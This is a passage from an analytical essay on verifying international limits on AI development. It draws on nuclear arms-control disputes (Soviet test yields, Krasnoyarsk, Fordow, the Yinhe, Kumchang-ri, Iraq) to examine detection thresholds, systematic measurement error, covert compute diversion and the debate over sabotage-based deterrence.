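If a missed breach (*M*) is nine times as bad as a false accusation (*F*), a government should accuse once the probability of a breach passes 10 per cent. If the two are equally bad, it should wait until the probability passes 50 per cent. People will disagree about the values of *F* and *M*, but the formula at least lets them see that they disagree about how bad each error is and not about the image.

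The probability needed to justify acting on an alarm also depends on the action. Another satellite image is cheap enough that a 0.5 per cent chance that the alarm is true may justify buying it. Inspections are limited in number, and a public accusation may damage the agreement. A monitor therefore does better with several thresholds than with one. It can use a low threshold to decide where to look again and require much stronger evidence before accusing anyone.

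A second look helps only if it can give a different answer. A passing cloud or a faulty reading will probably be gone by the next image. But a large cold store that resembles a data centre in January will still resemble one in February, so twelve monthly alarms about it are little better evidence than one. Similarly, an analyst who relies on visible fans will miss every data centre built to Amazon's standard design. Statisticians call errors random if they vary unpredictably from one measurement to the next, and systematic if they are the same each time.

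### Why Soviet nuclear tests looked too large

A systematic error was at the centre of a long argument about whether the Soviet Union was breaking the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The treaty, signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, roughly the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had ratified it, but both said they would keep to the limit. In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

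At that size, nobody had trouble detecting an explosion or telling it from an earthquake. The difficulty was in measuring it, which a conference paper from 1988, *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, calls "remarkably contentious". American seismologists estimated the yield from the strength of the waves that reached their instruments, using a formula of the form

*M* = *A* + *B* log *Y* + bias correction.

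*M* is the seismic magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is to base 10. The seismologists derived the constants *A* and *B* from explosions of known yield, mostly American tests in Nevada. The bias correction allows for differences between test sites.

The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of P waves, the compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth. The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan is old, cold and solid, so it transmits P waves well. An explosion there produced a larger signal at distant instruments than an identical one in Nevada. The Office of Technology Assessment put the difference at about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. Measurements of heat flow and electrical conductivity added to the evidence from explosions by showing that much of the western United States lies on hot rock.

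The resulting error in the yield depends on *B*, but the American constants were classified. If we assume that *B* lies between 0.75 and 1, ignoring an offset of 0.35 would multiply every estimate of a Soviet yield by between 2.2 and 2.9. A 150-kiloton test would appear to be about 340 to 440 kilotons. The American government applied a correction, but government-supported panels of scientists repeatedly advised it to use a larger one, and it raised the figure several times. A correction that was too small by just 0.1 would make each 150-kiloton test look like one of 190 to 200 kilotons.

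Taking more measurements doesn't remove an error that they all share. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, combining three independent methods of estimating a nuclear test's yield, each accurate to within a factor of 2, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.5. But this reduces only the random error. If all three methods rely on the same wrong correction, they will agree on the wrong yield, and the same error will recur at the next test. A hundred tests measured above the limit would then look like a consistent pattern of cheating to someone who doesn't know about the error.

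### Reading the pattern

Supporters of the accusation had a reasonable answer to the argument about bias. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, calls any correction for the bias "at best an educated guess". It adds that tests in the same area share the same bias, so analysts can compare them with each other very accurately. Most of the tests that seemed too large took place in one area, Shagan River in Kazakhstan, and the think tank thought their pattern strongly suggested a violation.

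The comparison is sound, but it can't show how large any of the tests were. The largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan became markedly bigger about two years after the treaty was signed. This implies cheating only if the earlier ones were already at the limit of 150 kilotons. If they were at 100, the Soviet Union could have increased them by half and still complied. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions that the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic site, which could also explain the increase.

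The most useful check was to apply the same method to American tests. Depending on the correction, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit, as did roughly the same number of American tests. If the American tests complied, a few readings above the limit are to be expected from a complying country, and the likelihood ratio of such readings is close to 1. Statistical studies, including one by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

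Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and his colleagues calculated yields for the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. With a correction of 0.35, P waves gave an average of 153 kilotons and a maximum of 176. Adding surface waves, where available, reduced the average to 150 and the maximum to 161. Sykes and his colleagues had chosen the correction to make the two kinds of wave agree, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

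Officials also misinterpreted the random error. A Defense Department witness told the Senate in 1987 that a test measured at 150 kilotons "may have, with 95 percent probability, an actual yield as high as 300 kilotons". The method he was describing was accurate to within a factor of 2, so the true yield would lie between 75 and 300 kilotons in 95 cases out of 100, and is very unlikely to be near 300. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of reading 150 or lower, and that three such tests had about one chance in 64,000 of all doing so. A state that cheats repeatedly therefore can't rely on random error to hide its violations. A systematic error in its favour would help it more, provided the state knew about the error and the monitor did not.

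Random error makes false alarms almost certain if there are enough tests. If the Soviet Union had conducted 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, there would have been a 92 per cent chance of at least one being measured at 225 kilotons or more. Designers also cannot predict a bomb's exact yield, so the treaty's negotiators had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations. Van der Vink and Paine note that people called this the "whoops" clause.

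The alarm threshold therefore had to be higher than the legal limit. The Office of Technology Assessment compared this to a police officer who ignores a reading of 58.7 miles an hour where the limit is 55. It suggested that a violation was likely only at a measured yield of about 180 to 190 kilotons. How good that threshold is depends on the measurement. The table assumes no systematic error and an alarm at 185 kilotons.

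| Accuracy of the method | Test of 150 kilotons raises a false alarm | Test of 225 kilotons raises a true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 2 | 28% | 71% |
| Within a factor of 1.3 | 6% | 93% |

With the less accurate method, a threshold of 185 would produce far too many false alarms about an innocent state. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but increase the number of missed breaches, and only better measurement would reduce both.

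### How the dispute was settled

The two governments settled the dispute by agreeing to measure each other's explosions at close range. Talks began in November 1987, and in December the Soviet Union accepted an American method called CORRTEX for one or two tests at its site. Engineers lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and they calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens, with a claimed accuracy of a factor of 1.3. Because the method does not depend on the rock under Kazakhstan, seismologists could compare its result with their own and correct the formula.

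Each country measured one of the other's tests in August and September 1988. In June 1990 they signed a new protocol that provided for on-site measurement of larger tests, and the treaty came into force that December. Calibration also helped in assessing the old accusations, because analysts could apply the better correction to past recordings. The Office of Technology Assessment had argued that the Soviet Union would hardly have offered to let Americans calibrate its test site if it had been cheating there. The offer is fair evidence of compliance, though a cheating government might also make one if it expected the other side to refuse.

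Analysts checking a limit on AI training could make the same kind of mistake. To estimate the computation in a run from the electricity it used, an analyst has to assume how many operations the chips perform per unit of energy. If Chinese chips perform half as many as assumed, every Chinese run will look twice as large as it is, and estimates from ten sites will seem to confirm each other because they share the same error. The two countries could guard against this by metering a few declared data centres on each side and comparing the results with estimates made from outside. This calibration would be harder to keep up to date than the nuclear one, because the rock under a test site stays the same while data centre operators replace their chips every few years.

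### A forecast of detection

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how a covert AI programme would fare under its *Plan A*, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". The group's model covers how much computing capacity China could divert without being caught and what happens in the years that follow.

For the first part, the group assumes that China begins diverting chips one year before the agreement, and that both China's diversion and US enforcement are competent. It estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation. In the version of the scenario with a covert project, China has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in the project at the start of 2029, or 0.25 per cent of the roughly 200 million worldwide.

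The second part depends on time, since a project that needs more than a decade to build superintelligence gives monitors many chances to find it. One member of the team wrote that they would be very confident by 2040 that no covert project existed. Much of that confidence comes from tools the scenario assumes people will develop, including reliable lie detectors and ways to verify AI work without exposing secrets. Without these tools, he was less sure, but still thought monitors would very probably detect a project of that size.

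A simple calculation shows how the result depends on its inputs. It uses the earlier formula for whistleblowers, with years in place of people, and assumes that monitors have the same chance of finding the project each year. The yearly chances are invented and do not come from the group.

| Chance of discovery per year | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% |
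| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% |

The formula also applies to years in which monitors find nothing. If a government initially puts the chance of a covert project at 30 per cent, and monitors would have a 20 per cent chance of finding one each year, its estimate falls to 12 per cent after five years without a detection. If the yearly chance of detection is only 5 per cent, the estimate falls to 25 per cent.

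The assumption that the chance of detection stays constant is doubtful, because a project is probably easiest to notice while the state is acquiring chips and building the site. A systematic error could matter even more. If monitors miss the site in the first year because it is underground and they are searching for cooling towers, they will miss it for the same reason in the tenth.

### Which inputs rest on data

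The size of the world's chip stock is the best-supported input. Epoch AI puts it at 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the whole stock grew as fast as new sales have been growing, it would reach about 320 million by the start of 2029, so the scenario's 200 million is plausible and even slightly conservative.

Some evidence suggests that the group's range for how much a state could divert is too low. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 amounts to about 3.3 per cent of the world's stock. The bottom of its confidence interval comes to 1.4 per cent, the top of the group's range. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the smugglers had more than three years, the chips went to many buyers, and inspectors working under an agreement might find a lot of them. But a government that expected an agreement could also start collecting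 chips more than a year ahead, which the group's estimate does not cover.

There are no data on the yearly chance of discovering a covert AI programme, because none is known to have been run under an agreement. Any figure has to come from older weapons programmes or from judgement. The older cases are an incomplete guide, since historians can count only the programmes that eventually came to light. The lie detectors are a hope about future technology, so it would be unwise to treat them as evidence that covert programmes can be detected now.

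The estimate of how long a covert project would need rests partly on data about how AI improves with more computation, and partly on the assumption that nobody discovers a much more efficient way to train AI. In the discussion that followed the launch of *Plan A*, one critic argued that researchers probably would, and that modest hardware might then be enough. The plan tries to slow such research, but it also requires developers to publish what they learn, so a covert team could use the same discoveries. If the time needed fell from ten years to three, monitors with a 10 per cent chance of finding the project each year would have a 27 per cent chance of finding it before it finished, instead of 65 per cent. The assumption about research therefore matters about as much as any the group makes about satellites or spies.

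Members of the AI Futures Project say they had different intuitions about covert projects while writing and remain substantially uncertain. They list the subject among those that most need further work.

Researchers who model nuclear proliferation have the same difficulty. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, use an index to compare the world's ability to detect a secret weapons programme with a state's ability to hide one. They start detection at 50 and concealment at 20 to reflect a general view that detectors are ahead. Concealment then improves along a smooth curve, while detection improves in occasional jumps. They describe the index as "not intended as a predictive tool". They think the main problem is ignorance of how the whole system behaves, rather than chance, such as whether a particular spy gets lucky.

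Models of this kind are much more useful for deciding what to improve than for judging whether a particular alarm is true. They can show, for instance, that restricting a dangerous training method may help more than buying another satellite. A government that needs a base rate to judge an alarm should try several, and be wary of any accusation that looks convincing with only one of them.

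## What true and false accusations have cost

Nobody can yet measure *F*, the harm from acting on a false alarm about a covert AI programme, or *M*, the harm from failing to act on a true one. Older accusations give some idea of how large both can be. The table compares five that the United States made, alone or with allies. The accusations about the radar and the enrichment plant were correct, and the other three were wrong.

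| Accusation | Main evidence | Confidence claimed | What settled it | Time to an answer | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk | Images of its location and direction | "Almost certainly" a breach, later a flat assertion | Soviet admission | 6 years | Obstructed arms talks, a wasted radar |
| Iranian enrichment plant at Fordow | Several years of intelligence on the site | Stated as fact | Iran acknowledged the plant and inspectors visited | 1 month | Sanctions on Iran |
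| Chemicals on the Chinese ship *Yinhe* | Intelligence about the cargo | Stated as fact | A search in port | 6 weeks | Lost credibility, a $13 million claim |
| North Korean reactor at Kumchang-ri | Tunnels, dams and the identity of the builders | Strong suspicion | A visit by American experts | 9 months | Food aid, trouble in Congress |
| Iraqi weapons programmes | Purchases, informants, images, past deception | "High confidence" | A search after the invasion | 2 years | War |

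These cases are famous, so they probably make accusations look more damaging than they usually are. For example, the private American protest that led India to call off its 1995 nuclear test did no known harm, except that India may have learned from it how to hide its next test.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build large early-warning radars only along their borders and facing outwards, because a radar in the interior could also help direct interceptors for a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty banned. In 1983 American intelligence discovered a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood more than 450 miles from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory, as *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* reported.

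The evidence was unusually good because the treaty limited the radar's location and direction, and satellite images showed both. Even so, the Reagan administration at first called the radar "almost certainly" a breach, and didn't drop the qualification until 1985.

The Soviet Union said the radar would track objects in space. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official who worked on arms control, conceded in an internal note that the radar contradicted the ABM Treaty, as a document in the National Security Archive shows. Moscow kept denying the breach for almost three more years. Another Soviet paper, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, complained that the United States had put its own new radar into service in Greenland.

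American officials were right about the breach but apparently wrong to think the location pointed to a nationwide missile defence. In Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), Michael Krepon reports a different explanation from two former Soviet arms control experts. They said the defence ministry chose a cheaper site inland because a permitted site in the far north would have had brutal weather and no infrastructure. An undeclared data centre could be a breach for similarly mundane reasons, such as an operator's wish to avoid paperwork.

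The United States insisted that the Soviet Union demolish the radar. In August 1988 it declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was demolished, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Soviet leaders offered to turn the site into a space research centre, and later handed it to the Academy of Sciences. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said that the dispute had become a matter of "face" and that the Americans were determined to extract an admission. American diplomats did look for a way to make demolition easier to accept. A memo to Secretary of State George Shultz, *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, suggested that the Soviet Union could dismantle the radar and salvage some of its investment for other uses.

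In October 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", openly violated the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He implied that the military had misled the civilian leadership. Given Katayev's note, this is a weak excuse for the last three years of denial. Under an AI agreement, however, a government could well deny a violation sincerely if a ministry or a company had hidden the project from it.

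The Soviet Union paid to build a radar it never used and then to demolish it. The radar also strengthened the American case for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile-defence programme, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow*. It is harder to say how much the accusation itself damaged relations. In *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, Podvig (2000) thinks they were already so bad in 1983 that nothing could really worsen them.

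### The plant at Fordow

On 25 September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. American officials said the plant would hold about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for a bomb or two a year. Iran had written to the IAEA four days earlier to say it was building a new plant, without giving the location.

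Inspectors visited Fordow in late October and found a nearly finished plant designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, none of which Iran had installed. After that, nobody disputed that the plant existed, but Iran has never accepted that it broke a rule. Iran said that Fordow was a backup in case somebody bombed its main enrichment plant, and that it had to notify the IAEA only six months before nuclear material arrived. The agency answered that Iran had agreed in 2003 to report new plants as soon as it decided to build them, and could not withdraw from that agreement on its own.

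The accusers lost very little by being right. The IAEA said that Iran's late declaration of the Fordow plant reduced its confidence that there were no other hidden sites, and the UN Security Council imposed further sanctions in June 2010. But Iran kept the plant and was enriching uranium there by January 2012. It stopped under the 2015 nuclear deal and resumed in 2019, after the United States had left the deal. American aircraft bombed Fordow in June 2025, nearly 16 years after the announcement.

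### The voyage of the *Yinhe*

In July 1993 American officials believed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying two ingredients of poison gas, thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, to Iran. An American diplomat interviewed for ADST's oral history *Spy vs Spy* (2018) said the embassy first asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether selling such chemicals abroad was illegal. The ministry said it was, and the American ambassador then told it that the United States had intelligence about the ship.

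China denied the claim. While American warships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe*, diplomats spent days persuading Gulf states to let it dock. President Jiang Zemin told visiting American congressmen there were no such chemicals on board, and China offered an inspection at Dubai, according to The Independent. Saudi officials eventually led a search of the ship's 600 containers at the port of Dammam. The Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says* reported that the State Department conceded on 4 September that the search had found no evidence of the chemicals.

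China demanded a formal apology and $13 million, and the People's Daily attacked the United States on its front page. The State Department would only call the affair "unfortunate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. The United States does not appear to have paid.

Some American officials still believed the original intelligence. They suggested the crew had dumped the chemicals or moved them to another ship at night, according to a Los Angeles Times (1993) editorial. The shipping line's directors called this "absolutely impossible" in the South China Morning Post's *Legal action threat over Yinhe search*. Analysts later explained away the evidence against Curveball's laboratories in much the same way.

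Hua, a former engineer in China's missile programme, told the Stanford University News Service he had heard from sources in China that the chemicals were on the original loading list but customs had stopped them. If so, the American informant had accurately described a plan, and the mistake was to assume that somebody had carried it out. Hua's account is second-hand, but analysts could easily make the same mistake with AI chips, since an intercepted order for 50,000 of them looks much the same whether or not the seller later cancels it.

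### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

North Korea froze its plutonium production at Yongbyon under a 1994 agreement, in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. In August 1998 The New York Times reported that American intelligence suspected a secret replacement under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. The military crew that had built Yongbyon was working there, and the volume of excavated soil suggested there was room for a reactor. The site also had dams and a pipeline that might have been part of a cooling system, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*.

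In November an American envoy spoke of "compelling evidence", but almost immediately said only that the United States was suspicious. Kenneth Quinones, formerly of the State Department, was sceptical. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, he pointed out that the country put many kinds of facility underground, and he suspected that intelligence officials had leaked the story to influence policy. If North Korea digs tunnels for everything, a large tunnel is about as likely without a covert programme as with one, although the choice of builders was better evidence.

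North Korea said that the site was for storing food and asked for $300 million to let anyone inspect it. It dropped the demand in March 1999, and the United States promised a programme to help it grow potatoes. NTI says that the North also received 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million. The American government insisted that the food was purely humanitarian, but the Arms Control Association noted press reports of a confidential document that promised 500,000 tons in exchange for access. The United States had already pledged that much in 1998, so it is unclear how much of the food, if any, was payment for the visit.

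Fourteen Americans went to North Korea in May 1999 and found "an extensive, empty tunnel complex". The State Department concluded that the complex was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor, according to the FAS guide to the site. But *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1999) reports that the department's spokesman admitted construction had not reached the stage at which any nuclear equipment would be present. The visitors therefore could not tell what the tunnels were for. A second team found the site unchanged a year later.

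The suspicion had meanwhile put the 1994 agreement in danger. Congress made funding for the fuel oil conditional on progress over Kumchang-ri, and President Clinton ordered a review of the whole policy. *Review of United States Policy Toward North Korea* (Perry, 1999) took about eight months to complete. If the agreement had collapsed then, North Korea would have been free to make plutonium because of a suspicion about an empty tunnel.

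The Agreed Framework collapsed in 2002 over a better-founded charge, that North Korea had been buying enrichment technology from the Khan network. American officials confronted North Korea that October. The United States then stopped the fuel oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted Yongbyon and, in 2006, tested a nuclear bomb. The false alarm about the tunnels had taken food aid and political effort to resolve. The 2002 accusation was right, at least about North Korea's intentions, but a much worse outcome followed because neither government had a way to deal with the breach while preserving the freeze on plutonium.

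### Iraq and the aluminium tubes

Governments had good reasons to distrust Iraq. It had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and hidden a biological programme from inspectors until 1995, and no inspector had worked there since December 1998. In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes.

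The main physical evidence for the nuclear claim was an order for 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts believed Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, because the alloy and the precise specifications seemed too good for ordinary rockets. Centrifuge experts at the US Department of Energy said the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick for centrifuges, and that their 81-millimetre diameter exactly matched an artillery rocket Iraq already made. Iraq also said the tubes were for rockets. The estimate recorded the disagreement but sided with the CIA, and officials then told the public that the tubes were really suited only to centrifuges.

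Inspectors returned in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets, and no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began 13 days later. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. In 2005 an American presidential commission said the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements.

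Inspectors had found a real breach in Iraq. One type of missile exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres, and Iraq was destroying those missiles under the inspectors' supervision when the war started.

By the end of 2011 nearly 4,500 American troops had died in Iraq, and the Iraq Body Count project had documented more than 100,000 violent civilian deaths. The US Congressional Research Service put American spending on the war at about $815 billion. The intelligence failure was only partly responsible, since the Bush administration had other reasons to remove Saddam Hussein. But Congress and the British parliament probably would not have voted for war without the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

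### How the costs differ

Even if the United States had paid China in full for the *Yinhe* and all the food for North Korea had been a fee for access, compensation and concessions would have totalled at most about $313 million, less than 0.04 per cent of what the United States spent on the Iraq war. A joint secretariat could reduce disputes over such payments by agreeing in advance what an accuser owes if a search finds nothing.

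Lost trust lasts longer, and can harm people who had nothing to do with the original mistake. In August 2013 the British government asked parliament to support military action in principle after a chemical attack near Damascus, in Syria. David Cameron, the prime minister, acknowledged that the Iraq episode had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion, and he lost the vote by 285 to 272. UN inspectors confirmed in September that sarin had been used on a large scale. Iraq was only part of the reason for the defeat, since many MPs had other objections to intervening, but it made an accurate warning harder to believe.

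Domestic backlash can occur in the accusing country or the accused one. In Washington, the tunnels gave opponents of the North Korean agreement a reason to withhold money from it. In Moscow, Shevardnadze faced complaints, apparently from the military, that dismantling the radar neglected Soviet interests. A government that admits a breach may need to show its critics that it gained something in return. Shevardnadze argued that the admission gave Moscow the moral right to question American radars in Greenland and England.

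Waiting had different consequences in each of the true cases. The Soviet Union never finished the Krasnoyarsk radar, so six years of argument over the breach did not leave it with a working system. The three governments publicly disclosed the Fordow plant before any centrifuges were in place, but the sanctions that followed were too slow to keep it from opening.

AI leaves less time to resolve accusations. The *Yinhe* affair took about six weeks to resolve. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish about 14 training runs of 10²⁵ operations. Whether such a delay would be disastrous depends on the breach. If a covert project needed a decade to gain a decisive advantage, as the AI Futures Project estimates for a small one, a delay of six weeks or even nine months would be tolerable. But a state that believed its rival was weeks from an irreversible lead would be much less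 willing to wait.

### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from that belief. It argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage a project that seemed close to succeeding. If every government expected this, none would try to race ahead. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

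The escalation ladder in Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal runs from espionage through covert sabotage of training runs, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. They also want states to build data centres away from cities and to develop inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services.

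MAIM does not need a treaty, so the target of an attack may not have broken any agreement. The monitoring problem is the same, but a false alarm does more harm. If inspecting an innocent site does 1 unit of harm and missing a dangerous project does 99, the formula *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*) justifies an inspection once the probability of a dangerous project passes 1 per cent. If sabotaging an innocent site also does 99 units of harm, a government should not attack until the probability passes 50 per cent. In the earlier example, a sensor and an engineer together gave a probability of 26 per cent, which is well above the threshold for an inspection but well below the threshold for an attack.

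A third independent source raised that figure to 88 per cent. If a government attacked five sites on evidence of that quality, and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one site was innocent would be 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 47 per cent.

The formula also shows why governments might attack on much weaker evidence. If leaders thought a rival's superintelligence would end their state, they might set *M* at 891 instead of 99, which would lower the threshold for sabotage to 10 per cent. Nearly nine out of ten attacks made at that threshold would hit innocent sites.

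An attack can also destroy the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. Three days after the Kumchang-ri story appeared in August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan because the CIA had a soil sample it said contained an ingredient of nerve gas. The United States never proved the claim, and there was no longer a working factory to inspect. If the United States had bombed Kumchang-ri too, its officials might still believe they had stopped a reactor.

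The lower rungs of the ladder are less dangerous. A covert attack that spoiled a permitted training run would waste money, and the victim might blame faulty chips. But a state that discovered the sabotage would know it had been innocent and have good reason to think its rival was the one seeking dominance.

### Can states observe each other well enough?

Jason Ross Arnold doubts it. His article, AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), appeared in a magazine that Hendrycks himself edits. Arnold imagines the United States noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and sabotaging what turns out to be a national cloud-computing project. He gives four reasons to expect such errors, or the opposite ones:

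- Chips and data centres are incomplete measures of progress, because a new algorithm may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a capable model that it had developed comparatively cheaply.
- A breakthrough might come faster than spies can report it and leaders can respond.
- Development takes place in many laboratories, often at several sites each.
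- The espionage needed to follow a rival's progress looks like an attempt to steal its technology, so monitoring can itself cause a crisis.

He also expects states to spread false information that understates their progress, and fears that each side would feel pressure to strike first.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) concentrates on the red line, the activity that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks has proposed drawing it at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. MIRI objects that AI takes over research gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. From outside, the automated project might look like any other busy data centre. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular,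 because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity that it needs those inspections to detect. MIRI would prefer earlier red lines that are easier to monitor, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studies the other with near-paranoid intensity. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence benefits from clear red lines and from being able to see what the other side is doing, and that AI offers neither. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a deterrent threat works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that some of them may not have heard of it.

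### The authors' replies

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor observability raises the risk of conflict, but blame the race to superintelligence rather than their proposal. They argue that frightened states would consider sabotage even if nobody had named it, and that MAIM at least gives them an escalation ladder, dialogue and inspections. This is a fair answer to critics who compare MAIM with a world at peace, but it is less convincing when the alternative is an agreement with inspections, because governments that have planned and practised sabotage may find it easier to attack than to wait nine months for an inspection.

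They also argue that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond, and that a red line can deter without being precise. For example, no rival has shut down the American power grid by cyberattack, although nobody knows exactly what the response would be. This addresses the worry about clarity, but it does not help a government decide whether a particular data centre has crossed the line. A vague line also makes it harder for an innocent state to know what to avoid.

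Hendrycks and Khoja are less convincing when they say that a rival which protected its AI projects and rejected demands for transparency would give "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. American officials similarly reasoned that Iraq's evasiveness showed it had something to hide, but the Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam had wanted to keep Iran unsure about his weapons. North Korea kept visitors out of an empty tunnel for months and asked for $300 million to let them in. A company may likewise harden its data centres against thieves, and a government may refuse inspections to protect military secrets unrelated to AI.

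MAIM's proponents compare it to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They published the comparison three months after the bombing of Fordow. Nobody doubted that site's location or purpose when it was bombed, because inspectors had first visited it in 2009. A suspected AI project might have no such record, so attacking it would carry a greater risk of acting on false intelligence, as the United States did in Iraq.

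In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a roughly 25 per cent chance that the threat would work. He multiplies three personal judgements: a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China would in that case carry out effective sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. He adds that even a successful standoff would last only if each side could verify that the other was not secretly breaking out.

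Other researchers would rather reduce the fear that makes weak evidence seem sufficient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making America's AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and expects progress to be gradual enough that neither would suddenly gain complete dominance. In the terms used here, both aim to lower *M*, so that a government can wait for better evidence. But Mazarr also recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure to protect them, which would make an innocent data centre much harder to tell from a covert one.

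## Testing an alarm without exposing its source

A government that decides to wait for better evidence still has to find it, and most ways of doing so reveal something to the accused state. The government can gather more intelligence on its own, ask the accused government in private, take the matter to a joint commission, demand a challenge inspection, or publish what it knows.

| Step | What the accused can learn about the monitor's sources | Time it has to remove evidence |
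|---|---|---|
| Collect again | Usually nothing, unless it notices a drone or an agent who asks new questions | No warning, so no reason to start |
| Ask privately | Which site or activity is under suspicion and, from the detail of the question, perhaps who talked | Days or weeks, until somebody visits |
| Go to a joint commission | The same, plus whatever evidence the monitor puts on the table | Weeks to years |
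| Demand a challenge inspection | The exact place, and sometimes the room | Hours to a few days |
| Publish | Everything that the evidence itself gives away | As long as it can keep inspectors out |

How much a delay matters depends on what the state has to hide. It can't remove a data centre's substation and chillers in a week. Chips are easier to move, although 10,000 H100s in standard eight-chip servers weigh about 160 tonnes and would need a convoy of lorries. A trained model is the easiest to move. One with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection could copy elsewhere in under half an hour. A few days' warning therefore does little harm to an investigation of an undeclared building, but it could ruin an investigation of a forbidden training run in a declared one.

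### Asking a careful question

A monitor should usually start by collecting intelligence again, because this is the only step that can leave the accused state unaware of the suspicion. However, any breach continues in the meantime.

The more detailed a private question is, the more it reveals about its source. Anyone with satellite images could ask what a large building with new cooling towers is for. Only an insider could have prompted a question about why half the chips at a declared site spent the night of 3 March on a job that is missing from the logs. If a dozen people knew about that job, the security service has twelve suspects. If it had told each of them a slightly different start time, a question that included the time might identify the informant. A vaguer question protects the informant but makes it easier for the state to avoid a specific answer.

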